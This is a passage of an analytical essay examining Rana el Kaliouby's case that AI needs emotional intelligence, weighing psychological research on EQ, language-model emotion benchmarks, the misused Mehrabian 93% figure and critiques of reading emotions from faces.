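# Rana el Kaliouby's argument that AI needs emotional intelligence

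## Who Rana el Kaliouby is and what she argues

Rana el Kaliouby is an Egyptian-American computer scientist, entrepreneur and investor who has spent her career on software that infers people's feelings from their faces and voices. Her best-known argument is that artificial intelligence has plenty of "IQ" but no "EQ", and that machines that deal with people need both. By IQ she means cognitive ability in general, not a test score. EQ is popular shorthand for emotional intelligence, the ability to understand and manage one's own emotions and to read and respond well to other people's.

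Her field is affective computing, which Rosalind Picard, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named in a 1997 book. El Kaliouby's doctoral dissertation, *Mind-reading machines* (2005), repeats Picard's definition of it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". This includes programs that display emotion without detecting any. "Emotion AI" is a narrower term, which el Kaliouby's company, Affectiva, uses for software that infers people's emotional and cognitive states from signals such as facial expression and tone of voice. In an article for MIT Technology Review, *We Need Computers with Empathy* (2017), she counted fatigue, attention, confusion and distraction among the states to detect, alongside happiness, sadness and anger. One of her standard examples is the drowsy driver, though few people would call drowsiness an emotion.

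### From Cambridge to Affectiva and after

El Kaliouby studied computer science at the American University in Cairo and earned a doctorate at Cambridge. Her dissertation describes a program that analyzes video of a face and estimates, in real time, whether the person is agreeing, disagreeing, concentrating, interested, thinking or unsure. Most earlier systems were designed to recognize six "basic" emotions, such as anger and fear. She thought these were of limited use because someone working at a computer is more often thinking or concentrating than afraid.

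Towards the end of el Kaliouby's doctorate, Picard came to Cambridge to give a talk, met her, and invited her to MIT's Media Lab as a postdoctoral researcher. There she worked on glasses for autistic children. A small camera pointed at whoever the child was talking to, and an earpiece told the child whether that person looked interested or bored. El Kaliouby told Tim Ferriss on his podcast (*The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*, 2020) that the children improved while they wore the device, but that her team did not get round to testing whether the improvement lasted once they took it off.

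When companies began asking for the technology, she wanted to hire more doctoral students, but the lab's director told her to start a company instead. She and Picard founded Affectiva in 2009. They avoided the word "emotion" with investors and chose the company's name because "affect" means much the same without the associations. By 2020 its two main markets were advertisers and media companies, which used its software to measure viewers' reactions to their videos, and carmakers, which wanted it to detect tired or distracted drivers. El Kaliouby also told Ferriss that Affectiva, though close to running out of money, had turned down almost $40 million from an intelligence agency because surveillance did not fit the company's rule that people must opt in.

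Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of eye-tracking technology, bought Affectiva in 2021 for $73.5 million, according to Daily Research News's *Smart Eye Buys Facial Expression Tech Firm Affectiva* (2021). El Kaliouby has since co-founded an investment firm, Blue Tulip Ventures, and hosts a podcast called *Pioneers of AI*. In the Masters of Scale talk *Humanize AI before it dehumanizes us*, she explained that her firm is looking for founders who build new kinds of AI devices, and that she thinks such devices must have empathy, among other things. She has therefore had a financial interest in her argument for most of the time she has been making it. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it may help explain why she so often lists applications alongside it.

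### Where the idea came from

El Kaliouby got the idea from Picard's book, which she read in Cairo in about 1998 while looking for a thesis topic. She says she concluded from it that computers need to understand human emotions just the way people do.

El Kaliouby found a theory for her work at Cambridge. In the Science Focus interview *Rana el Kaliouby on teaching computers to read our emotions*, she recalls presenting her plans there, where an audience member told her she should look into autism. That led her to the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, who runs the university's Autism Research Centre. He works on theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others from their behaviour. Psychologists in this tradition call the lack of this ability mind-blindness.

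El Kaliouby applied the term to machines, writing in her dissertation that existing interfaces are "mostly mind-blind". A computer may wait indefinitely for input from a user who has left, or start a heavy, irrelevant computation while the user is rushing to meet a deadline. She defined a mind-reading machine as one that is aware of its user's state of mind and adapts its responses accordingly. In 2006 she taught an MIT course with Picard and two colleagues, *Autism Theory and Technology*, which was based on the same comparison between computers and autistic people who struggle to interpret a tone of voice or a facial expression. She then wrote *Affective Computing and Autism* with Picard and Baron-Cohen, which proposes that the two fields work together, both to make tools for autistic people and to improve technology for everyone else.

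I think the autism research also helps explain the form of her later slogan. As she noted in her dissertation, developmental psychologists often treat mind-reading as a specific faculty, separable from general intelligence. If a person can have one without the other, it makes sense to describe a machine as having only one of them.

El Kaliouby tells a story about her laptop in nearly every talk, and the version in her TED talk, *This app knows how you feel*, is typical. As a new student in Cambridge, she spent more hours with her laptop than with any human being, but it could not detect whether she was happy, stressed or confused. When she wrote to her family in Egypt, sometimes in tears, she could show them how she felt only with a sad-face symbol. The story contains two complaints that are easy to confuse. The laptop could not detect how she felt, and her family couldn't tell either because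 she was communicating with them through it. Each complaint has grown into its own argument.

### How the wording changed

El Kaliouby's diagnosis has hardly changed since 2005, though she now describes it differently. At Cambridge she used the term "mind-blind". In her TED talk, filmed in May 2015, she used the phrase "lots of I.Q., but no E.Q." and modeled a better device on an emotionally intelligent friend, who notices how you feel and reacts.

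A year later she stated the claim most carefully in a post on Affectiva's blog, *5 Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Emotion* (2016). She wrote that AI systems need emotional intelligence if they are to interact with humans. The post splits this ability into sensing and adapting. The system detects a person's emotional state using a sensor, such as a webcam, and prior knowledge of how people behave. It then adapts its actions, inferences and decisions to that state. Her examples were social robots, virtual nurses and cars.

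El Kaliouby brought this argument to a wider public in op-eds in 2017. In *Computers can now read your emotions*, for the World Economic Forum, she wrote that the need was urgent because people had begun to talk to their devices and treat them as something like company. In her MIT Technology Review article, she also worried that younger people, having grown up with screens that leave emotion out, were losing some of their ability to empathise. The next year, according to Moore (2018) in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Empathy to Work*, she told a Fortune conference that people need a "social contract" with their technology and will trust machines only if the machines understand them.

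By 2020, when she published her memoir, *Girl Decoded*, "emotion blind" had become el Kaliouby's usual phrase, and it recurs in her texts from that year. In *Building Ethical, Empathic, and Inclusive AI*, an essay issued to accompany the book, she explains that traditional computers neither recognise emotion nor respond to it. She used the phrase again that year in *Artificial intelligence has a high IQ but no emotional intelligence*, illustrating it with her experience of giving talks over video during the pandemic. She could not see her audiences' faces and had no idea whether anyone was paying attention.

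El Kaliouby gave the most recent version of her argument in the talk already mentioned, at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas. Masters of Scale's *Why the Future of AI Must Be Human-Centric* (2026) lists the talk for 15 March 2026. She added two points to her earlier argument. First, she called for new benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. She said the existing ones measure IQ and the industry builds only what it measures. Second, she said machines "absolutely" need emotional and social intelligence to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence.

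This last claim goes further than the one of 2016, at least on its face. "If a machine deals with people, it needs EQ" leaves open that a machine that proves theorems or folds proteins can do without it. The AGI claim makes EQ part of general intelligence itself. She had made a similar argument before. In the 2016 post, she also called emotional intelligence a key component of any intelligence, human or artificial, because people with severe emotional deficits are often unable to make important decisions. In her dissertation, she had already cited neuroscience indicating that emotions help regulate reasoning and that people who lose emotional aptitude through brain injury reason worse. In 2026 she added that the goal of AGI depends on emotional intelligence.

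### The argument in five premises

El Kaliouby is a speaker and an advocate, and nowhere sets her case out as a formal argument. Put together from the texts above, it goes like this:

1. Among people, EQ matters at least as much as IQ.
2. The same holds for machines that deal with people.
3. Today's machines have IQ but no EQ.
4. People show their feelings mainly in face, voice and body, so machines must sense these.
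5. Machines that sense people's feelings and adapt to them serve people better.

The conclusion is that developers should build AI of this kind wherever it meets people.

She has stated premise 1 more strongly at some times than at others. She told Ferriss that emotional intelligence is "equally important". In the April 2020 essay, she wrote that EQ "rather than IQ" determines success in business, relationships and even health. By 2026, she was saying that it mattered "arguably even more". The rest of her argument would still work if EQ merely mattered a good deal, so a reader who doubts how she ranks EQ against IQ can still accept her conclusion.

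The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is an analogy. People with high EQ, el Kaliouby says, are more likeable and persuasive, and they make better leaders and partners. She believes the same is true of technology. The 2016 post gives part of the reasoning, which is that without emotional intelligence a social robot or a virtual nurse will not truly understand its users, build rapport with them or get them to change their behaviour.

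Human emotional intelligence includes understanding and managing one's own emotions, but the machine version that el Kaliouby proposes includes only reading people and responding to them. She writes in the 2020 essay that her goal is "not to build emotive computers". When Science Focus asked whether an empathetic machine must have feelings, she said that it simulates empathy and doesn't need feelings of its own.

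Premise 3 is a claim about the state of technology, so it needs rechecking every few years. El Kaliouby has softened it a little. In 2020 she said computers were "totally lacking" in EQ, and in 2026 she said the industry was "really lagging", though she still called technology completely oblivious to nonverbal signals.

Premise 4 concerns those signals. Her research began with the face, and Affectiva later added the voice. She ultimately wants multimodal sensing, which combines channels such as face, voice and posture to infer a person's state. She wants this because she believes that words carry only a small part of what people communicate (7%, by the figure she gave in Austin). If so, a system that reads only what its user types misses most of the evidence, however well it interprets the words.

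As for premise 5, a system can sense emotions without adapting to them. Affectiva's first product measured viewers' reactions to advertisements and reported them to the advertiser, but it didn't adapt anything to the viewer. The benefit that el Kaliouby promises to users depends on adapting, as when a learning program offers a frustrated student a different explanation or slows down for a confused one.

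### The argument about human empathy

Unlike the first, the second complaint in the laptop story is about harm to people's dealings with one another, with the machine only as the channel between them.

El Kaliouby argues that more and more human contact passes through devices, which strip out expression, gesture and tone. Someone who posts a cruel remark does not see the face of the person who reads it. Over time, people get used to acting as though others' feelings were not there. *Reading Your Face* (Hackford, 2020) quotes a line from *Girl Decoded* saying that computers "have trained us to behave" as if nobody could read anybody's emotional cues. The habit then carries over into offline life. In the 2020 essay, el Kaliouby links it to what some social scientists call an "empathy crisis", and her examples include the trolling of shooting survivors. She warns that people who keep using emotion-blind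 technology risk losing their real-world social skills, which is why her motto is to humanise technology "before it dehumanizes us".

She thinks people depend too much on their devices to put them away, so she would rather put the missing signals back. For online talks, she imagines a live graph that rises when the audience smiles and falls when it gets bored, based on the faces of people who have agreed to be analysed. The software would have to recognise expressions and pass that information on, but it would not have to respond to anyone, because the people at either end would provide the empathy.

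Either argument could therefore be right even if the other were wrong. An assistant that noticed its user's frustration could be a better assistant even if emotion-blind devices did no damage to human empathy. Or the devices might do that damage, but the remedy might be quite different, such as more time spent face to face. El Kaliouby usually presents the two arguments together, and the phrase "emotion blind" makes that easy because she applies it both to a computer that cannot read its user's emotions and to a social network on which users cannot read each other's.

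## What emotional intelligence means in people and in machines

Psychologists use the term "emotional intelligence" for two different things, and el Kaliouby draws on both. Peter Salovey and John Mayer, who introduced the modern concept in 1990, meant a set of mental abilities, which psychologists can test with tasks that have better and worse answers, much like those in an IQ test. The model has four branches, most of which *Emotional Intelligence and the Big Five as Predictors of Students’ Performance* describes. Perceiving emotions means decoding other people's verbal and nonverbal cues and expressing one's own feelings appropriately. Using emotions means drawing on them to think and make decisions. Understanding emotions means knowing the words for them and being able to reason about their patterns. The last branch is managing one's own and other people's emotions.

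In 1990 Salovey and Mayer were not sure that these skills belonged together, but *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, which presents the latest version of their test, ranks emotional intelligence among the "broad intelligences", alongside verbal and mathematical ability and below general intelligence. It puts the correlation between emotional intelligence and the others at about 0.60. If this is right, el Kaliouby's claim about AGI has some support, because emotional intelligence in humans is one part of general intelligence. But her contrast between IQ and EQ would also fit people less well than it seems to, since those who score high on one tend to score high on the other.

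The journalist Daniel Goleman made the term famous with his 1995 bestseller *Emotional Intelligence*. His broad version includes self-regulation, empathy and social skill. Researchers call measures of this type "mixed", and most are questionnaires on which people rate themselves. *Emotional Intelligence and Transformational Leadership* quotes Goleman calling emotional intelligence the "sine qua non of leadership". He also argued that it could matter more than general mental ability for success in life. *Ability-Related Emotional Intelligence*, an introduction to research on the ability version, says he did so "without sufficient evidence".

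In her 2020 essay, el Kaliouby credits Goleman with changing how people think about intelligence, but she defines EQ there as a list of abilities. Contagious' *Rana el Kaliouby*, an interview about her memoir, defines it more narrowly as understanding people's nonverbal cues and adapting to them in real time. So she defines EQ roughly as Salovey and Mayer do, but her claim about how much it matters is Goleman's.

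### Does EQ predict success better than IQ?

Most tests of el Kaliouby's claim that success depends on EQ "rather than IQ" have looked at job performance, which supervisors usually rate. Researchers report the result as a correlation between test scores and performance, where 0 means the scores don't help predict performance and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares how strongly different measures correlate with job performance. The correlation is 0.31 for general mental ability, 0.30 for emotional intelligence measured with personality-style questionnaires, and 0.22 for emotional intelligence measured with ability tests. None of these is large, since a correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the differences in performance between people, and one of 0.22 for about 5%. Structured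 job interviews had a higher correlation, at 0.42.

For decades the standard figure for mental ability was 0.51, which would have counted decisively against el Kaliouby's argument. Sackett and colleagues think it was too high because of a statistical correction. People who get hired differ less from one another than applicants do, which makes a test look less useful than it is. Researchers adjusted their results upwards to compensate, but they applied adjustments from studies of applicants to studies of existing staff, where the problem is usually small. Some personnel psychologists still think the revision went too far. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which covers 40,740 people in studies from this century, reports a figure of only 0.22. That is probably the fairer comparison, because the research on emotional intelligence is also recent,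 and it puts mental ability level with the ability tests of emotional intelligence.

*Why does self-reported emotional intelligence predict job performance* (2015) found a correlation of 0.29 between questionnaire scores and supervisors' ratings, which vanished once the researchers controlled for personality, mental ability, self-confidence and a few other things. So the questionnaires mostly measure traits that psychologists already measured under other names. Emotional skill may still be useful at work, because the controls included ability-based emotional intelligence. An earlier meta-analysis, *The relation between emotional intelligence and job performance* (2011), however, found that all three types of measure it compared had substantial importance in predicting performance, even alongside intelligence and personality.

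El Kaliouby's claim has the strongest support among people who run their own businesses. PsyPost's *Emotional intelligence is more important for being a successful entrepreneur* (2021) describes a meta-analysis of 40 studies, covering 65,826 entrepreneurs, in which emotional intelligence mattered more for success than mental ability. PsyPost also covered a large review that linked emotional intelligence to higher well-being and happier romantic relationships.

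This research therefore supports "as well as IQ", which is all her conclusion needs, but not "rather than IQ", at least for ordinary jobs.

### From people to machines

In an interview with Rodger Dean Duncan, el Kaliouby said she had read that emotional intelligence predicts success for people and asked herself, "Why should computers be any different?"

The benefits of high emotional intelligence in people may not carry over to machines. The studies of these benefits compare people with one another, and those who score high on the questionnaires also tend to be more conscientious and emotionally stable, traits a machine doesn't gain from a camera. Success also means something different for a machine. Persuasiveness, one of the benefits el Kaliouby lists, mainly helps the persuader, and it isn't obvious that users gain from a more persuasive device. I would put more weight on the simpler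 argument that some jobs can't be done well without regard to how the other person feels. A tutor who doesn't notice that a pupil is lost will teach badly, whether the tutor is a human or a machine.

How much emotional intelligence such a job requires depends on whether the term covers recognising an emotion, reasoning about it, responding well to it, or feeling it. El Kaliouby gave Duncan the hypothetical example of a phone that detects its owner's anger just before they send a message and asks whether they would rather come back to it later. The phone could do this without feeling anything, but it would have to recognise the anger and reason about it enough to connect it with messages that people regret. It would also have to respond with some tact, because a clumsy warning could make things worse.

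El Kaliouby's argument requires a machine to respond well to people's emotions. Recognizing emotions and reasoning about them matter because they help it do so, and she has said that it doesn't need to feel them. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) take a similar view in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*. They distinguish cognitive empathy, which is accurate reasoning about emotions, from affective empathy, which is feeling with someone. They argue that many applications can help people feel heard without affective empathy.

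A system that comforts people well without a camera or microphone is a hard case for el Kaliouby. Schlegel and colleagues cite a study of medical questions that patients had posted in an online forum. An early ChatGPT, version 3.5, answered using only what the patients had typed, and raters found its replies better in quality and significantly more empathetic than those of physicians.

The machine had no EQ on the definition el Kaliouby gave Contagious, because it read no nonverbal cues. If so, a machine without EQ dealt with people rather well, which casts doubt on premise 2. On Salovey and Mayer's definition, which also counts verbal cues, it had at least some EQ. That keeps premise 2 but undermines premise 4, since the words were enough. The second reading seems better to me. El Kaliouby could fairly answer that the physicians were typing too, and that a good doctor in the same room as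 the patient would have noticed more. We can't tell from the forum study how much more, or whether it would have led to a better reply.

The case also does not show that a machine can do without understanding altogether. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* that models that relied on stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel" got lower ratings for their replies. If someone writes that the cat they have had for three years is missing, "you must be very upset" is accurate but does not help much. A good reply has to respond to the details, so the system must make sense of them.

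### How language models do on the tests

Schlegel and colleagues tested premise 3, that machines have no EQ, directly by giving language models the tests that psychologists give to people. In December 2024 and January 2025, they gave five tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations. The researchers compared the average scores with those of the people who took the tests when their designers first tried them out.

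| Test | What the test-taker has to do | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Choose the most effective action for someone in an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Choose the emotion that a situation would cause, or the cause of an emotion | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Name the two emotions that a character feels in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
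| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Choose the most helpful thoughts when upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | Choose how to deal with the emotions of a colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

Overall the models averaged 81% and the people 56%. Even the weakest model, Gemini 1.5 flash, reached 76%. A typical question describes an unpleasant supervisor leaving Alfonso's workplace and asks whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. (The answer is presumably relief.)

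The human groups consisted largely of students, but when the researchers later gave the original tests, two of them shortened, to 467 adults recruited online, the average was still only 62%. Several of the tests are on the internet, so the models could have been trained on the questions. That can't easily explain why the models scored highest on the regulation test, whose questions are under copyright. ChatGPT-4 could also write new versions of all five tests. On average, these were as difficult for people as the originals, and raters judged only 12% of the new scenarios to be close to an old one.

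None of these models came out of affective computing. *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* distinguishes systems that engineers train specifically to recognise emotions, as Affectiva did, from emotional competence that emerges in more general models. El Kaliouby spent two decades on specialised systems, but much of AI's ability to reason about emotions seems to have emerged in the more general ones.

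Models look less capable in tests published in 2026. Lv and colleagues wrote 480 items in Chinese and English and tested nine models on them, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On the questions with right and wrong answers, the best model averaged 64% in Chinese and 57% in English. Questions about concealed emotions were the hardest, and no model got more than 39% of them right in English. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature but offers nothing better, and the junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most of the models interpreted this as hurt, but the correct answer was dislike or dissatisfaction.

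Lv and colleagues also compared how well the models comforted people in open conversation, and the ranking changed a great deal. GPT-5, among the best at the factual questions, came last of nine in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi-k2, a Chinese model with a mediocre score on the factual part, came first in English. GPT-5's weakness was that it tended to move quickly to solutions. When a woman said her husband had come late to their anniversary dinner without a gift, it briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered her a list of communication techniques.

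*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split using real conversations. Eleven American adults held 200 text chats with language models, on topics from hobbies to money. They marked when their mood shifted, what the model was doing and what they wanted it to do, and wrote the reply they would have preferred. Eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, then had to predict all this from the conversation.

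Opus 4.7 was best at guessing which of two replies the person preferred, but it was right only 65% of the time, when chance would give 50%. For five of the eleven models, the ranking of replies had a slight negative correlation, on average, with the participants' own. All the models were poor at naming the exact emotion, though this was a hard task because they had to choose from 20 words, some of them close in meaning, such as "jittery" and "nervous". Opus 4.7 also came last at predicting which kinds of behaviour the participants wanted. There were only eleven participants, so I wouldn't rely on the exact order of the models. The more important finding is that a model's skill at one of these tasks is a poor guide to its skill at another.

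If it is so easy to recognise emotions without responding to them well, a machine that gets better at recognising them won't necessarily get better at responding. This is awkward for el Kaliouby's argument in a way she may not expect.

### Is the industry lagging?

According to Masters of Scale, El Kaliouby told her audience in Austin that "all of the benchmarks in AI today" are very IQ-focused. Taken literally, this was wrong. Lubrano and colleagues list several earlier tests of emotional skill, including EQ-Bench (2023) and EmoBench (2024). Their own benchmark and one by Lv and colleagues appeared in May 2026, two months after the talk.

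El Kaliouby's case is stronger if she means the benchmarks that the industry watches most closely. Lubrano and colleagues agree that the usual measures of progress towards general intelligence largely neglect social perception and empathy. They also point out that EQ-Bench scores correlate strongly with scores on general reasoning tests, so the benchmark may not be measuring emotional intelligence in particular. I think this is a less serious problem than it sounds, because the two abilities also correlate in people.

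Whether the industry is "really lagging" depends on the test. Language models answer written questions about emotions better than the average person but are inconsistent at working out what a particular person wants to hear, and neither result amounts to having "no EQ."

The best reply on el Kaliouby's side is that a written test can't measure how well a machine perceives a live person. One of the four parts of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test measures how well people recognise emotions from nonverbal cues, but Schlegel and colleagues didn't use it. The stories they did use already describe the evidence of emotion in words. In one, a woman at a concert feels like singing and dancing, and her heart beats faster when the singer comes on stage. A machine in the room would have to detect that evidence itself. The two benchmarks from 2026 have the same limitation, because their conversations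 are typed.

I think this reply succeeds, but it leaves her with a smaller claim, that machines lack part of one of the four branches of emotional intelligence rather than emotional intelligence as a whole. Even that claim has to be checked against models that take in images and sound.

### Did devices make people less empathetic?

El Kaliouby's second argument, that emotion-blind technology wears away human empathy, needs different evidence. In the best-known study, from 2011, Sara Konrath, a social psychologist at Indiana University, and her colleagues combined surveys of nearly 14,000 American college students from 1979 to 2009 and found a sharp decline in empathy, according to Scientific American. Vox's *Compassion is making a comeback in America* says that the average student in 2009 reported less empathy than 75% of students three decades earlier.

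Such surveys ask people how far they agree with statements like "I feel tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me". They cover empathic concern, which is compassion for others, and perspective-taking, which KRDO explains as the ability to imagine other people's viewpoints. Both are self-reported, so the survey wouldn't reveal that a student had become worse at reading faces if the student hadn't noticed.

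The decline then reversed. Konrath, Breithaupt and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018*, extended the analysis by nine years and drew on three sets of data. They found that empathy reached its lowest point in about 2007 or 2008 and then rose, almost to the levels of the 1970s according to a press release that Public (2024) distributed. But a much smaller study of 178 people, Vitaglione and Van Allen's (2024) *Is Trait Empathy Still Declining in American College Students*, found that an emotional measure of empathy had recovered while a cognitive one had kept falling. That result would fit el Kaliouby's argument better if it held up in larger samples, because she worries partly about people losing the skill of understanding one another.

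The fall and recovery in empathy don't show how devices affected it. Live Science's *Today's College Students Lack Empathy* reported at the time that Konrath and her colleagues suggested rising media exposure as one cause of the fall. They also suggested changes in parenting and growing pressure to succeed. Vox's article, in a passage quoted in NextDraft's *Mixed Emotions*, acknowledges that nobody can say with certainty why empathy fell or exactly why it rose.

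The timing is still a problem for el Kaliouby. Apple began selling the iPhone in 2007, and over the next decade smartphones and social media became part of nearly every American student's day. If technology that hides people's feelings strongly reduced empathy, we would expect empathy to have fallen fastest in those years, but it recovered. Something else may have raised empathy by more than the devices lowered it. Konrath, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Kids Are Alright*, date the rise to the period after the Great Recession, and hard times might have made people more considerate. But el Kaliouby can no longer use a general decline in empathy as evidence for her argument. She would need studies that compare similar people who use such technology more and less or, better still, an experiment that changes how much they use it.

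## Reading feelings from face, voice and body

In Austin, el Kaliouby attributed 7% of communication to words, which leaves 93% for facial expression, intonation, gesture and posture, according to Masters of Scale's transcript. The numbers come from two experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 1967. Neither experiment measured communication in general. If el Kaliouby's split were right, premise 4 would need little more support.

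### Where the 93% comes from

Mehrabian studied how people judge a speaker's feelings when the signals conflict. In the first experiment, students heard single words, such as "dear" or "terrible", in tones of voice that often didn't match the meaning. The tone influenced their judgements far more than the word did. In the second, students heard the word "maybe" in different tones while looking at a photograph of a face, and the face influenced their judgements about one and a half times as much as the tone.

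No participant judged words, tone and face together. As Dori-Hacohen explains in *93% of all misinformation is nonverbal* (2024), the combined result appears only in the last paragraph of the second paper, which gives words a weight of 0.07, tone 0.38 and the face 0.55. Both experiments included tone, so it could link the two comparisons. The face has roughly one and a half times the weight of tone, and tone has more than five times the weight of words.

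The weights belong to a formula for how much a speaker seems to like someone. If −1 stands for dislike and +1 for liking, a speaker who says something unkind (−1) with a warm voice and a smile (+1 each) scores −0.07 + 0.38 + 0.55 = 0.86. The listener should therefore take the remark as friendly.

This is a reasonable description of teasing, but it doesn't generalize far. Lapakko (2007), in *Communication is 93% Nonverbal*, points out that the words could have almost no effect because the script was a single word. He reports that the second experiment had 37 participants, all women studying psychology. A textbook chapter, the University of Minnesota's *Nonverbal Communication*, says there were 17 and that nobody has replicated the results. Other experiments have produced quite different ratios. In a 1992 experiment on happy and sad moods, words spoken in a flat voice had about four times as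 much influence as facial expressions in a silent film.

Mehrabian told Lapakko that applying the 7% figure to all communication was "absurd". His example was a message telling someone which drawer of his desk contains an eraser. Dori-Hacohen suggests imagining a TED talk in a language you don't know. You might pick up the speaker's attitude, but you would understand far less than 90% of the talk.

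Many others have made the same mistake. Of 79 websites that Lapakko checked in 2007, 75 repeated the numbers uncritically. El Kaliouby had been more careful when she was Affectiva's chief executive. The company's speaker's page from that time, *Dr. Rana el Kaliouby*, quotes her applying the three percentages only to "inferring your mental states". That is closer to what Mehrabian studied, though it still covers many more states than liking. She added that most of the industry was therefore ignoring 93% of the available data, but this doesn't follow, because the weights describe how far each channel swayed a listener, not how much information it contained.

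People do often trust the face and voice over the words when these conflict. Someone who says "I'm fine" through clenched teeth probably isn't, and a system that receives only the text will miss that. But Dori-Hacohen stresses that words and expression work together most of the time, and then a system may manage well with the text alone, as ChatGPT did in the forum study.

Premise 4 can support el Kaliouby's argument without the 93% figure if face, voice and body provide a machine with useful information that the words don't. Whether they do depends on how well the machine can interpret them.

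### From a face to a feeling

According to Georgia Tech (2025), the most common design for emotion AI uses the same facial recognition technology that unlocks phones. The software finds a face in the picture, then follows points on it, such as the corners of the mouth and the ends of the eyebrows, from one video frame to the next.

The next step is to label these movements as action units, the visible muscle movements that Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen numbered in their 1978 Facial Action Coding System. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the list, in which action unit 4 is a lowered brow, 12 is the lip-corner pull that makes a smile, and 23 is a tightening of the lips.

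The software assigns an emotion only after this step. Researchers have proposed several combinations of facial movements for anger. One is a lowered brow, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips (4 + 5 + 7 + 23). Another replaces the tightened lids with a raised chin. The combinations that Barrett and colleagues compare all include the lowered brow but differ in the other movements.

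A multimodal system might also measure the pitch and loudness of the voice and the angle of the shoulders, then combine these with measurements of the face into a single estimate.

Facial movements are easier to check than the emotions inferred from them. Two trained people can watch a video frame by frame and agree that the brow went down, but they can't confirm in this way that the person was angry. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, a review, calls the coded movements "objective" but treats inferring emotions from them as a further step whose validity raises complicated questions.

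### El Kaliouby's doctoral system

El Kaliouby's program at Cambridge worked on three levels. At the lowest level, it tracked points on the face and extracted simple actions, such as the head pitching down or one eyebrow going up. It used sequences of these actions to recognise nine displays: a nod, a shake, a tilt or a turn of the head, a lip-corner pull, a pucker, an open mouth, visible teeth and raised eyebrows.

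At the top level, the program had a dynamic Bayesian network for each of the six mental states, a statistical model that estimates something hidden, here the state of mind, from visible signs and its previous estimate. A head shake, for example, raised the probability that the person was disagreeing and, by a little less, the probability that they were unsure. It lowered the probabilities that they were concentrating or thinking. The program used signs from roughly the last two seconds, because el Kaliouby had found in experiments that people need about that long to recognise such states reliably. It updated the six probabilities six times a second.

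She tested the program on 164 short videos of actors from a DVD that Baron-Cohen's group had made to teach people to recognise emotions. It chose the right state 77.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. In an earlier experiment with videos from the same DVD, people had reached 71% at best.

The second test was harder. At a computer vision conference, 16 volunteers acted the six states in front of a camera, with people walking behind them and no special lighting. The program, which had learned only from the DVD, got 63.5% of these 88 videos right. Eighteen people who watched the same videos averaged 54.5%, and the best of them did about as well as the program.

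Beating people on ordinary video was impressive in 2005, but the test measured only how well the program could identify the state each volunteer had been instructed to act. Nobody knows what the volunteers were feeling. Some of them acted so badly, or so unusually, that none of the 18 viewers gave the intended answer. The program did best on videos that people also found easy. Its accuracy rose to 80% on the 11% of videos where at least 85% of the viewers agreed with one another.

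The program's mistakes also show how much can go wrong before any question about emotion comes up. When a woman in one video moved her body sideways, the program registered a head shake and changed its verdict from concentrating to unsure. It also misread volunteers who talked while acting, because it treated the movements of speech as expressions. It recognised only 27% of the conference videos of thinking. One volunteer had scratched his chin, which most people would find a helpful clue, but the program could not use it.

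### Affectiva and its successors

Affectiva turned to deep learning, in which a program learns from a very large number of labelled examples which patterns go with which label. Its speaker's page gives figures of 6.7 million faces and 4 billion video frames from 87 countries.

So much data should help with the doctoral system's problems with poor lighting, beards and unfamiliar faces, but it can't correct the labels. If the people who label the frames mistake concentration for anger, the program will learn the same mistake from four billion frames. Campolo, in *Labels and Emotions*, argues that psychologists of expression and machine-learning engineers found each other's work so compatible because both relied on pictures of faces with emotion words attached. The dataset that Georgia Tech describes, a typical example, sorts faces into groups such as "happy", "contempt" and "surprise". Engineers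 have trained several emotion AI systems on it.

Most commercial programs are proprietary, according to Georgia Tech, so outsiders can't easily examine them. Academic researchers have reported very high scores for their own programs, but mostly on easy material. *Spiking neurons-based facial emotion recognition* cites a model that scored 99.5% and 96.5% on two standard sets of photographs, but notes that it could not adapt to natural data. The people in such sets pose each emotion on request, so their expressions are unusually clear. Even babies, whom adults tend to pull faces at, rarely see the exaggerated expressions that emotion researchers use, according to KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research*.

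Many general-purpose models now accept photographs and speech as well as text. They can at least receive nonverbal signals, so el Kaliouby's remark that technology is completely oblivious to them is out of date. But even a model that detected every facial action unit perfectly would still have to infer the feeling from the face, and that inference may be the real limit.

### Why the same face can mean different things

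Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, is the best-known critic of claims that software can make this step. Her 2019 review, whose co-authors included a computer vision specialist, names Affectiva among the companies that say they can already detect emotions from faces. It tests what the authors call the common view, that each emotion has a characteristic facial expression and can be diagnosed from it.

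Barrett and colleagues find that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they give three reasons not to conclude more than that. First, expressions have limited reliability because people show the same emotion in many ways. Someone who is angry may scowl, smile, laugh or keep a straight face. Second, expressions lack specificity, since people also scowl when they are confused or concentrating. Third, researchers have not documented well enough how culture and situation change the pattern.

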